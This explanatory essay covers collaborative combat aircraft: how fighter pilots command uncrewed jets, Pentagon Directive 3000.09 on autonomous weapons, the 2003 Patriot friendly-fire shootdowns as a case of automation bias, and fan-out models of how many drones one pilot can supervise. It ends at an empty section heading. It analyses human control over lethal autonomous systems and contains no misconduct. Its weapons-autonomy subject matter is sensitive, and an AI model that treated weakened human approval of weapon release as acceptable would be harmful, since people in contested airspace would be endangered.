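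This is much less work than flying a second aircraft by remote control, but the pilot still has to look at the tablet and keep a hand free to use it. Michael Atwood of General Atomics, which sells the drones, flew in a jet with such a tablet and found it "really hard to fly the airplane" while also thinking about the drone. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* quotes both Atwood and John Clark, then the head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works. Clark said the Air Force broadly saw a tablet as perhaps the fastest way to begin experimenting, though it "may not be the end state." A year later, Lockheed Martin (2025) described the controls in the F-22 test as "simple and intuitive," but it published no measurements of the pilot's flying or workload.

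In February 2026, an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 again, this time over California. SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* reports that government software running on the F-22, with an interface from Autonodyne, replaced the earlier tablet. The pilot ordered the drone to fly combat air patrols, changed its waypoints and had it respond to simulated threats. Building the controls into the fighter should help, if only because the pilot no longer has to manage a separate device in a hard turn, but the pilot still needs time to decide what the drone should do.

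### Where an order can go wrong

The simplest mistake is to pick the wrong target. Two contacts may be close together on a small screen, and a pilot pulling several g may touch the wrong one. The jet would then carry out the order, and no safety limit would stop it, because intercepting the wrong aircraft is just as safe to fly as intercepting the right one. To help prevent this, the jet can repeat the target and task to the pilot before it acts, much as pilots read back instructions from air traffic control. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, requires something close to this. The operator's display must clearly distinguish the operator's actions from the system's and give feedback on the system's status. The XQ-58A's remote pilots lacked clear feedback of that kind.

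A pilot can also pick the right symbol and still be wrong about where the target is, because the display is always slightly out of date. A fighter at 300 meters a second covers three kilometers in ten seconds. At seven g it can reverse direction in about 14 seconds, so a contact that the display shows flying away may already be coming back. The uncrewed jet can correct for this if it has its own sensors on the target, but if it relies on the same outdated track as the pilot, it will fly to the wrong place. Worse, when two aircraft cross, a tracking system can swap their labels, so that an order to attack one becomes an order to attack the other.

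The link may also fail altogether because of jamming, terrain or a turn that puts the aircraft's own body between the antennas. If a CCA responded with a fixed routine such as flying home, as older drones do, an enemy could remove it from the fight by jamming it. A more capable jet could finish a task it had already accepted and rejoin the pilot at an agreed place. Under the directive, a weapon system must break off an engagement or get further input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other constraints its operators intended. In that case, an aircraft without a link must break off because it cannot get that input.

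How well the new jets handle this is still largely untested in public. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists several issues the Air Force still has to examine, including electronic interference, interrupted communications, the limits of the drone's autonomy, and the authorization of its weapons.

Even a correct order can put the uncrewed jet on a collision course with the crewed one. The agent has to avoid an aircraft whose pilot may turn without warning, and it gets that aircraft's position partly from the datalink. If the pilot starts a five-g turn and the position on the link is two seconds old, the crewed jet will be nearly 100 meters from where a straight-line prediction puts it, which is almost two-thirds of the 500-foot separation that pilots keep in training. An uncrewed jet in close formation therefore needs either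 a fast link or its own sensors to track the other aircraft, plus a rule for what to do when it has neither. The safest rule is probably to move away to an altitude the pilot has agreed to avoid.

### Four demonstrations

The four public tests below covered different parts of this chain. They differed in who gave the orders and how much of the fight was real.

| Date | Who commanded, and from where | Aircraft commanded | What was simulated |
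|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Battle manager aboard an L-39 jet | Two L-29 jets | Two enemy jets, sensors, weapons |
| December 2025 | Virtual F/A-18 | Two BQM-177A target drones | The F/A-18 and two enemy aircraft |
| February 2026 | Operator on the ground | One YFQ-42A | Not described |
| October 2026 | Pilot of an F-22 in flight | One YFQ-44A | Combat tasks |

In the 2024 test, Skunk Works and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory put a "battle manager" in an L-39 trainer, with a touchscreen for assigning targets to the two L-29s. The agents then worked together against the simulated enemies by sending commands to the jets' autopilots. It was the third test in a series and the first with a person overseeing the agents in real time. The War Zone describes the battle manager as riding in the L-39, which suggests that someone else was flying it. If so, the test left out the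 main difficulty for an F-22 pilot, who has to give orders while flying a single-seat fighter.

The Navy's test took place on December 11, 2025, at its sea range off Point Mugu, California. Southern Maryland News Net reports that two BQM-177As, small jets normally used as targets for gunnery and missile practice, flew with Shield AI's Hivemind software. A virtual F/A-18 acted as mission lead and ordered them to defend assigned patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated aircraft tried to enter. A Navy official, Veronica Wesson, said it was the first time the team had flown a fully autonomous aircraft on a mission beyond the sight of its remote-control operator. Because the F/A-18 was virtual, nobody had to give orders under g-forces, and the fighter could not collide with anything.

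In the February 2026 flight, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick program flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A for four hours under one operator on the ground, according to Airforce Technology. The flight tested the software more than it tested command. Four hours is long enough to show that the software can run steadily on an actual CCA, but an operator at a desk with only one aircraft to watch has a much easier job than a fighter pilot.

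In July and the following months, crewed fighters flew alongside both types of CCA. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that the fighters did not control the drones on those flights. In early October, an F-22 pilot did control a drone, giving a single YFQ-44A "high-level tactical directives" that its software turned into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force will use the data for software integration and further testing.

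The October flight is the most relevant of the four because it used the aircraft the Air Force is buying and the fighter that will command them first, but it involved only one CCA. In the tests with two uncrewed aircraft, either the commander was probably free of flying duties or there was no real lead fighter. None of the four put a single-seat pilot in charge of several CCAs against a real opponent, which is the situation the Air Force is preparing for.

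### Missiles fired from uncrewed jets

In a July 2026 missile test, the YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base with an AIM-120 under its wing. According to Anduril's description, quoted in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the company's Lattice software received a target track, an operator ordered the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired. Anduril called it a beyond-line-of-sight strike. The target existed only as data, and Military Times describes the missile as inert, which presumably means it had a working motor and no warhead.

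The test showed that an operator's order could reach the jet and release a real missile, but it could not show whether the operator would have identified a real target correctly. The target was beyond line of sight, so the operator had only the track to go on, the same information the software had.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator decides to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White says the tests show that CCAs can carry out the weapon sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters." Both statements can be true if a person chooses the target and authorizes the attack, and the aircraft then gets into position, prepares the missile and picks the moment to launch. But "parameters" could mean one named aircraft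 or anything hostile inside a large area, and the human has much more control in the first case.

General Atomics has since announced a weapons shot from the YFQ-42A, which the Air Force had scheduled for the autumn. The promise that a human will decide whether to fire applies to the whole CCA program, including that aircraft.

According to Trevithick, two other countries fired first, both in December 2025. A Turkish Kizilelma launched two Gökdoğan missiles, one at a real target drone. Trevithick does not say who authorized the launches. In a successful test later that month, the Royal Australian Air Force and Boeing used an MQ-28 Ghost Bat to fire an AIM-120 at a jet-powered target drone. Boeing says that a crewed F/A-18F found the target and shared its position, and that an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft, who had taken charge of the MQ-28, authorized the shot.

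In the Australian arrangement, the fighter crew supplied the target information, and someone in a larger aircraft, who had a wide radar picture and did not have to fly, made the decision to fire. This probably leads to better decisions than having a single-seat pilot do everything. But it requires keeping a large, vulnerable radar aircraft within reach of the fight, and it depends on two working links instead of one.

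### What the Pentagon's directive requires

American policy does not require a person to approve every attack, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Many people, including some in the US military, believe it does. In 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, an Army officer working on defenses against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement at some point. The CSIS paper says Pelini was "simply wrong."

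The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to leave people "appropriate levels of human judgment" over when and how autonomous weapons use force, but does not specify what level is appropriate. It divides weapons into classes and requires senior officials to review some of them. It does not ban weapons that choose their own targets.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track, and rank possible targets and decide when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control over which ones to attack. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further help once someone has activated it. It is still autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop it.

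Much therefore depends on what counts as a specific group. The directive's example is "a particular flight of enemy aircraft." A general class of target, such as one model of fighter, does not qualify. The definitions would sort a pilot's orders to a CCA roughly as follows.

| Order from the pilot | Class of weapon it requires | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack this aircraft | Semi-autonomous | No |
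| Attack this flight of four when there is a good shot | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any fighter of this model in the area | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoot down missiles coming at my aircraft, under my supervision | Autonomous, defending a crewed aircraft | Probably not |

The review depends on what the weapon is designed to do, so one autonomous mode is enough to require it, even if pilots seldom use that mode. Three senior officials must approve the system before formal development, and three must approve it before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials approving the system must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets and that operators can understand the system and switch it on and off. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an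 urgent military need. Congress addressed these waivers in the defense act for fiscal 2026, in a section that AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists under the heading "Notification of waivers."

The last order in the table falls under an exemption for supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption covers only "materiel" targets, which plainly include an incoming missile. It is less clear whether they include an enemy fighter with a pilot in it, and the directive leaves the term's definition to the Pentagon's general dictionary. Another exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles. A CCA defending an F-22 or itself might therefore need less review than one sent to find and attack targets.

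The Air Force's promise about CCAs is stricter than the directive, because it leaves every decision to release a weapon to a person. But the promise covers only one program, and the service could relax it without any change in the law. If the service gave CCAs a mode for choosing their own targets, the directive would normally require the senior review, though the public might not hear of it. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

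Frequent software updates complicate this further. A new version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Changes made after operational testing also need enough testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. For the CCAs, someone will have to judge repeatedly whether an update is large enough to need a new review.

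The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so the update may alter some of the requirements described here. The memorandum gives mixed signs of the update's direction. It criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system.

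Other Pentagon documents suggest an interest in looser control. In April the military revised its doctrine for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report, quotes the new text as envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." The text adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two statements do not conflict, because the official was describing the present and the passage is from a chapter on the future.

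### How approval can become a formality

A rule that a person must approve each shot protects people only if that person has a real chance to say no. The US Army learned this in Iraq in 2003 with the Patriot, a ground-based missile system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles.

On March 23, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired. The British inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have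 reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile that hit the radar but hurt nobody. Then, on April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who had helped draft the original Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers brought to a ready state. The commander meant this as a preparation, but the battery was in an automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire at once.

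People nominally controlled the firing in both cases. In the Tornado case, the person who approved the attack had only the system's own classification to go on. In the F/A-18 case, people took an action without knowing it would release the missiles. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited defending against a heavy missile attack, and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

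When friends vastly outnumber enemies in the sky, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing, which is why trust in the Patriot system was so dangerous. According to the task force, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. They also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is an error rate of only about one in 20,000 sorties, but it means that two of the Patriots' 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft.

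A CCA pilot could end up in the Patriot crew's position. If the display marks a contact as hostile and offers a button to approve the attack, the pilot's approval adds little unless the pilot has information the software lacks and enough time to use it. That information might come from a radio call from a friendly aircraft, a visual sighting, or an independent sensor. A pilot who approves 200 recommendations in training without ever finding a wrong one will probably approve the next one quickly too, so training should include some that are wrong.

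The comparison has limits. A Patriot crew that waits too long may die, and so may the people it is defending. Nobody is on board a CCA, so its operator can often wait for a second look, even at the risk of losing the jet, which makes careful approval easier. But when the target threatens the crewed fighter, waiting puts the pilot's own life at risk.

### Limits set before the fight

If approval in the last few seconds is often worth little, people might make better judgments in advance. Before the mission, commanders and pilots could agree where and for how long a CCA may fire, what kinds of target it may attack, and what proof of identity it needs. They would have hours to think, and could consult lawyers and intelligence officers and test the limits in a simulator. The aircraft would then act within those limits. The directive already works partly this way, since it requires weapons to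 finish an engagement within the time and area their operators intended.

Supporters of this approach can point out that every long-range missile shot already relies on it. A missile averaging 1,000 meters a second needs 50 seconds to reach a target 50 kilometers away, and its own radar finds the target in the last part of the flight, most of a minute after the pilot decided to fire. The directive treats such missiles as semi-autonomous provided that tactics maximize the likelihood that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Jamming can stop a CCA from firing if it needs a new approval for every shot, but limits set in advance keep working when the link fails.

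The objection to relying on limits agreed in advance is that a crowded air battle changes faster than anyone can plan for. A damaged friendly aircraft may fly home through an area that was supposed to hold only enemies. A strike may run 20 minutes late, or an airliner may wander off its route. The agreed limits would then permit something nobody wanted.

A jet at 300 meters a second covers 180 kilometers in ten minutes. To be sure that no friendly aircraft will enter the area during a ten-minute permission to fire, a commander would therefore have to know about every friendly aircraft within 180 kilometers of its edge. A one-minute permission reduces that distance to 18 kilometers, but someone would have to renew it 30 times for each CCA during a 30-minute patrol. With several aircraft, the renewals would soon distract the pilot from other tasks. They would also tend to become a formality,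 recreating the Patriot crew's problem.

A force can use both advance limits and live approval, since they fail in different circumstances. Wide permission to fire makes most sense where friendly and civilian aircraft are unlikely to be, or against targets that are hard to mistake, such as a missile flying at the F-22. In mixed airspace, a person should confirm each target, and the CCA should hold fire if the link drops. The decision is hard in a jammed fight in mixed airspace, where holding fire may get the pilot killed and firing may kill friendly aircrew. No setting of the limits removes that choice, so commanders will have to decide beforehand which risk they prefer.

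### Who answers for a shot

The Pentagon's position is that software cannot be responsible. A department official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command." This matches Directive 3000.09, which requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapons it covers to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The official also said that a human operator had always been in the loop under the directive, but its text requires less than that.

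Responsibility is harder to assign when a CCA shoots down a friendly aircraft after several people have each acted reasonably than when one person makes one bad decision. Suppose a radar operator on another aircraft passes on a track, the software labels it hostile, and an F-22 pilot with ten seconds to decide approves the attack. Just before the launch, two tracks cross and the system swaps their labels. The pilot chose a legitimate target, but the missile hit a friendly aircraft. Under the directive this would be an "unintended engagement," and preventing those is largely the job of the people who design, test and approve the system. Blaming only the pilot would be unfair and would leave the fault in the system uncorrected.

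Investigators could work this out only if the aircraft recorded the track it received, the picture the pilot saw, the exact order and the moment the jet acted on it. The directive calls for technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, which would cover such records. It also requires monitoring for new problems once a system is in use, though there is some reason to doubt how thoroughly the military does this. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment. The survey covered many kinds of AI tool, so it is only indirect evidence about CCAs.

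Congress may put part of this into law. The Senate's version of the annual defense bill, as NOTUS described it in June, would require the military to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment," but it does not define the phrase any more closely than the directive does. For a pilot directing CCAs, the rules of engagement and the design of the display will probably define it in practice, because together they determine whether the pilot has time to refuse a shot.

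## How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one pilot to direct. Trevithick reports that proposals have ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. On December 1, 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the service's acquisition office, told a training and simulation conference that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected." He said that operators in general already face more than they can handle in real time, and that the decisions left to a pilot with CCAs would have to be fairly simple.

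The proposed ratios are hard to compare because they can count different things. The planned fleet of 1,000 autonomous aircraft, for example, is based on buying two per fighter. A pilot could take off with four, pass two to another controller and direct only one during an attack. The relevant figure for workload is fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise before performance falls.

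### Neglect time, interaction time and waiting

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived fan-out with ground robots in mind. A robot that has just received an order does well for a while. Then it reaches an obstacle or finishes the job, and its performance drops until someone attends to it. Neglect time, NT, is how long it stays above an acceptable standard when left alone. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator takes to understand the problem, decide what to do and give a new order. One robot therefore takes up IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, and the number of robots that would fill that time completely is the inverse:

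FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

If a CCA does well for 60 seconds after each order and an order takes 15 seconds, it occupies the pilot for 15 seconds in every 75, or 20 percent of the time. Fan-out, the number of aircraft one pilot can supervise, is then 5.

This result assumes a perfect rotation, in which each aircraft needs help just as the pilot finishes with the one before, and the pilot notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time, WT, for the periods when an aircraft needs attention and does not get it:

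FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

| Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 15 seconds | None | 5 |
| 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 3 |
| 10 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 1.3 |

The last row is closer to combat, where an enemy's turn can make an order given ten seconds earlier useless. A pilot in that position can supervise one aircraft properly but has little time for another.

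The revised formula counts waiting as if it used up the operator's time, although an operator can help one aircraft while another waits. The waiting term is better understood as a penalty for the time that aircraft spend performing badly. Cummings and Mitchell describe the formula's result as an upper limit rather than an exact prediction.

The inputs are also hard to measure, because most of the effort of an interaction is thought, which nobody can time directly. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* therefore measures how long robots stayed active and how many an operator kept going, then uses the formula to calculate the interaction effort. That effort tends to grow with the number of vehicles, because the operator has to remember what each one is doing and can do. If supervising five CCAs raised the time for each order from 15 seconds to 20, fan-out would fall from 5 to 4 before counting any waiting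 time.

Neglect time can also be misleading. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A CCA circling far behind the fight would have a long neglect time but contribute little.

### When several aircraft need help at once

Waiting builds up even when the average load looks comfortable. Suppose each CCA needs attention in 20 percent of moments, independently of the others. With *n* aircraft, the chance that two or more need it at the same moment is

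1 − 0.8ⁿ − *n* × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

If each aircraft needs the pilot's help 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once 18 percent of the time with four aircraft and 50 percent of the time with eight. The real overlap would be greater, because an aircraft left waiting still needs help when the next one runs into trouble. Eight aircraft would need 160 percent of the pilot's time, so the queue of waiting aircraft would keep growing.

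In combat, a missile launch or a burst of jamming can affect all the aircraft at once, so their needs for attention are not independent. Suppose that an enemy attack makes all four CCAs need attention 10 percent of the time, and that each needs it 11 percent of the remaining time. Each CCA still needs attention about 20 percent of the time overall, and the pilot faces two or more requests at once slightly less often than if the needs were independent. But all four need help together about 10 percent of the time, compared with 0.16 percent if their needs were independent.

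If each order takes 15 seconds, the last of the four CCAs waits 45 seconds. A long-range missile can cover about 45 kilometers in that time. The pilot's own jet is probably under the same attack, so the pilot may not give the CCAs any orders at all.

A mission's average workload can therefore look acceptable even if the pilot can't handle the workload for a few minutes of it. This is a reason to model workload as it changes. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) does this by adapting fan-out to predict overload during supervision.

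### Four drones at a desk

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defenses. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. This occurred seven times in the easier half-hour session and 13 times in the harder one. The planning software had four versions, each used by three people. The simplest displayed the schedule as a table, and the next as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

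Including the time drones spent waiting for their operator lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator apparently had not noticed the problem, and 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone. Some operators forgot to fire and left a drone circling, and some let one fly into a defended area. Even with the most automated software, predicted capacity fell by 36 percent, because the software handled the firing but operators still had to notice everything else.

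People who received the recommendations became absorbed in perfecting the schedule, and in the harder session they noticed problems later than people using the most automated version. This suggests that software meant to reduce workload can distract its users, although the evidence comes from only three people.

The 264 seconds may also be too high. Cummings and Mitchell counted an operator as unaware if a drone had a problem and the operator was doing nothing, so someone who was still thinking about the problem would count as unaware too. Their simulation ran several times faster than real time, which makes the waits a poor guide to how long a real aircraft would be left alone. The main finding, that people lose track of vehicles that seem to need no help, is easier to apply to CCAs than any of the numbers.

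### Pilots who had to fly as well

In their master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, McMullen and Grass (2013) measured how commanding drones affects a pilot's flying. They asked 34 F/A-18 aviators in simulators to hold close formation, about 80 feet from a lead aircraft. Each flew three five-minute sessions. In one the pilot only flew, in another the pilot also used a targeting pod to find a tank, and in the third the pilot flew while using a tablet to send six drones to find and destroy a missile site.

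McMullen and Grass discarded one pilot's data because the pilot didn't follow the instructions. Among the remaining pilots, the average gap to the lead aircraft grew with either extra task, and grew most with the drone task. Three pilots fell back more than 650 feet on average during the drone task, and the last column excludes them.

| Session | Average gap, all 33 pilots | Average gap, without those three |
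|---|---|---|
| Flying only | 166 feet | 160 feet |
| Flying and targeting pod | 238 feet | 221 feet |
| Flying and six drones | 281 feet | 235 feet |

Most pilots flew about as well with the drones as with the pod, but a few almost stopped flying formation. An air force choosing a standard number of CCAs per pilot would have to decide whether to set it for the average pilot or for the ones who struggle. Flight hours would not identify the struggling pilots in advance, because McMullen and Grass found no evidence that experience helped among pilots with 400 to 3,200 hours.

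The pilots rated the two tasks as about equally demanding, so their ratings alone would not have shown the difference in their flying. About three-quarters of the pilots finished the drone task. All the pilots had trained extensively with the pod but had only just learned the tablet, which may explain some of the gap between the two.

A later simulator study added enemy aircraft. Nine former military pilots each flew a fighter and commanded three drones against four opponents, with ten minutes to win before a friendly bomber arrived. In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) used video of those flights to build a computer model of the pilot's workload. They scored each task on a standard scale, added the scores of tasks done at the same time, and assumed that a person can't keep up once the total reaches 60.

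In the model, the pilot's workload averaged 42.3 with the drones and 33.8 without them, an increase of about a quarter. In a typical run it stayed near 40 while the pilot navigated and watched the drones, then rose above 60 when a radio call came in during an attack. The average workload was manageable, but the pilot was overloaded when tasks coincided. Andrews and colleagues thought the brief peaks might be worth it, because an average of 1.6 enemies survived when the pilot had drones and 3.8 when the pilot fought alone. But a lone fighter against four enemies is a weak baseline, and the model does not show whether three drones are better than a second crewed fighter, which would bring its own pilot.

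There is little evidence on larger numbers of aircraft. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), five military helicopter pilots assigned tasks to up to seven drones in a simulator, without also having to fly. They were occasionally told to look at a particular drone, and an eye tracker measured how long they took to find it. The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four and 0.67 with seven.

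Shillig and colleagues conclude that pilots began to lose track somewhere beyond two drones, well below the five to seven the researchers had expected. Their figures only weakly support this, because four drones were nearly as easy to supervise as two and none of the differences was statistically significant. The pilots' mistakes are more informative. Pilots sometimes looked at the wrong drone first, often the one they had dealt with most recently. A pilot who does this in a fight could give an order to the wrong aircraft.

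Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out directly by adding vehicles until the team's total performance stops improving. None of these experiments did that with pilots who were also flying. Recent CCA simulator studies, including the one with 13 fighter pilots, have mostly given each pilot four aircraft throughout, and in October the F-22 pilot directed only one real CCA.

### What flying leaves for the CCAs

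A fighter pilot can probably supervise fewer aircraft than a ground operator, because the pilot also has to fly and fight. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. If each CCA needs 20 percent of a person's time, someone with no other tasks could supervise three without exceeding that limit. If flying the fighter, watching for threats and talking on the radio take 30 percent, only 40 percent is left, which is enough for two. In a hard fight, the pilot's own jet might take all the available time, and the pilot may be unable to touch a screen during a hard turn.

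Some differences favor the fighter pilot. A squadron pilot would have far more practice than people with two hours of training, and CCAs should need less help than the drones simulated in 2008. A pilot in the air may also understand the fight better than someone at a desk. These advantages would shorten interaction time and lengthen neglect time, but nobody has published measurements of either for the new jets.

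The same arithmetic applies to the proposed ratios. If 40 percent of the pilot's time is available, eight CCAs could each get 5 percent, enough for one 15-second order every five minutes. Three CCAs could each get an order about every two minutes. Two groups of aircraft that start 100 kilometers apart and fly toward each other, each at 300 meters a second, would meet in less than three minutes. In that time, a pilot with eight CCAs could give each at most one order, and many would get none.

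The Air Force has also promised that a person will decide on every weapon release. If all eight CCAs took one shot in those three minutes and each approval took 15 seconds, the approvals alone would take two minutes. One pilot could plausibly supervise eight aircraft on a patrol or while they carry extra sensors and missiles to the fight. During the fight, the pilot would have to approve shots in batches or much faster than 15 seconds each, and would have less chance to catch a mistake. Three aircraft per pilot is more realistic in a fight, but each would still need to be able to go two minutes without help.

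### More autonomy and simpler orders

The most obvious remedy is to make the CCAs more independent. If neglect time rose from 60 seconds to 180, while the order and the wait each stayed at 15 seconds, fan-out would rise from 3 to 7. But the wait might grow, because an aircraft that seldom needs help is easy to forget. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, even the most automated drones lost a third of their predicted advantage to inattention.

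Autonomy can also make orders harder to give. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time but takes its instructions in formal logic. Writing those instructions could use up the time its autonomy saves. With CCAs, pilots and planners can avoid some of this by specifying the details before takeoff, when a long interaction does little harm.

Giving a drone a high-level order is only a little easier than steering it. In the workload model of Andrews and colleagues, telling a drone to attack a target scored 6.6, and steering it with basic commands scored 7.3. Planning what three drones should do scored 11.8, and deciding whether to override one scored 11.2. These scores come from a scale rather than from measurements of the pilots, but it makes sense that deciding what to do would be harder than giving the order. High-level orders help more by reducing the number of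 orders the pilot has to give.

A pilot can also give one order to a whole group. *MUM-T testing in the jet simulator "Pilot-in-the-Loop"*, from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, describes trials in which German Air Force pilots each flew missions with up to three uncrewed jets and a swarm. Giving one order to four aircraft takes about a quarter of the time of giving four separate orders, but it does not reduce the number of problems that follow. If each aircraft runs into trouble at random about once a minute, a group of four does so about once every 15 seconds. The pilot could treat the group as a single unit only if the aircraft settled most of these problems among themselves, for example by having one take over another's target.

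### Software that filters and advises

Cropsey compared the display a CCA pilot needs to a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. The comparison describes the goal well, but unlike a phone, the display must predict which of a hundred incoming facts the pilot needs in the next ten seconds. A filter that hides routine messages will sometimes hide an important one, leaving the pilot with no reason to look at an aircraft in trouble. Unnoticed trouble of this kind was already the largest source of waiting in the desk experiment.

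Dudek's German doctoral thesis, *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (2025), describes four simulator studies in which German fighter pilots guided several uncrewed aircraft. The pilots could give orders by touchscreen buttons, touchscreen gestures, voice, or looking at an object and pressing a button. The best method depended heavily on the situation, so Dudek recommends offering more than one. This seems right for a fighter, because a pilot who can't reach the screen can still speak or look.

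Dudek also compared software that proposed a plan with software that criticized the pilot's own plan. Criticism could help pilots notice the system's errors, but it made interactions longer, which reduces the number of aircraft one pilot can supervise. That tradeoff is worthwhile for choosing a target but not for choosing a patrol route.

Practice may help with problems that the display can't fix. *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* (2026) found that 45 minutes of training reduced errors and response times when people checked targets that drones had proposed. Perceived workload fell by a similar amount without the training. As with the F/A-18 aviators, how busy people felt was a poor guide to how well they were doing.

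### Another person to share the work

McMullen and Grass argued that their results showed the value of a second crew member, who could manage the drones while the pilot flew. They did not test this, but the arithmetic supports it. A person who spends no time flying could use the full 70 percent on CCAs and supervise three instead of two, without having to stop whenever the fighter turned hard. The two would still need to talk to each other, which would reduce the gain. The bigger obstacle is that the F-22 and F-35 have one seat, and adding another would mean a different aircraft.

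A controller in a separate aircraft avoids that problem. According to New Atlas' *US Navy seeks new tactics for combat drone era*, the Navy can connect its F-35 simulators with the E-2D, a radar aircraft, and the EA-18G, a two-seat electronic-warfare jet, both of which can manage groups of drones. The E-2D's crew includes specialists who already direct other aircraft. Australia used a similar arrangement for its MQ-28 missile shot. One reason to keep some control in the fighter, according to New Atlas, is that a carrier or shore base would take at least 1.5 to two seconds to respond.

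That delay matters little for an order to patrol but a great deal for an order to turn away from a collision. A sensible division would have the controller manage CCAs that are traveling, searching or waiting, and the fighter pilot manage one or two that are about to attack. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to pass drones to each other smoothly, so the technology to do this may exist.

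Each handover takes time because the new controller has to work out where the aircraft is, what it is doing and what the last controller intended. Cummings and Mitchell call this "cognitive reorientation" and could not separate it from the rest of the interaction time. If it takes 20 seconds, a pilot who receives a CCA 30 seconds before an attack has 10 seconds left to make decisions. Handovers should therefore happen while the fight is still far away.

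### How checking changes the number

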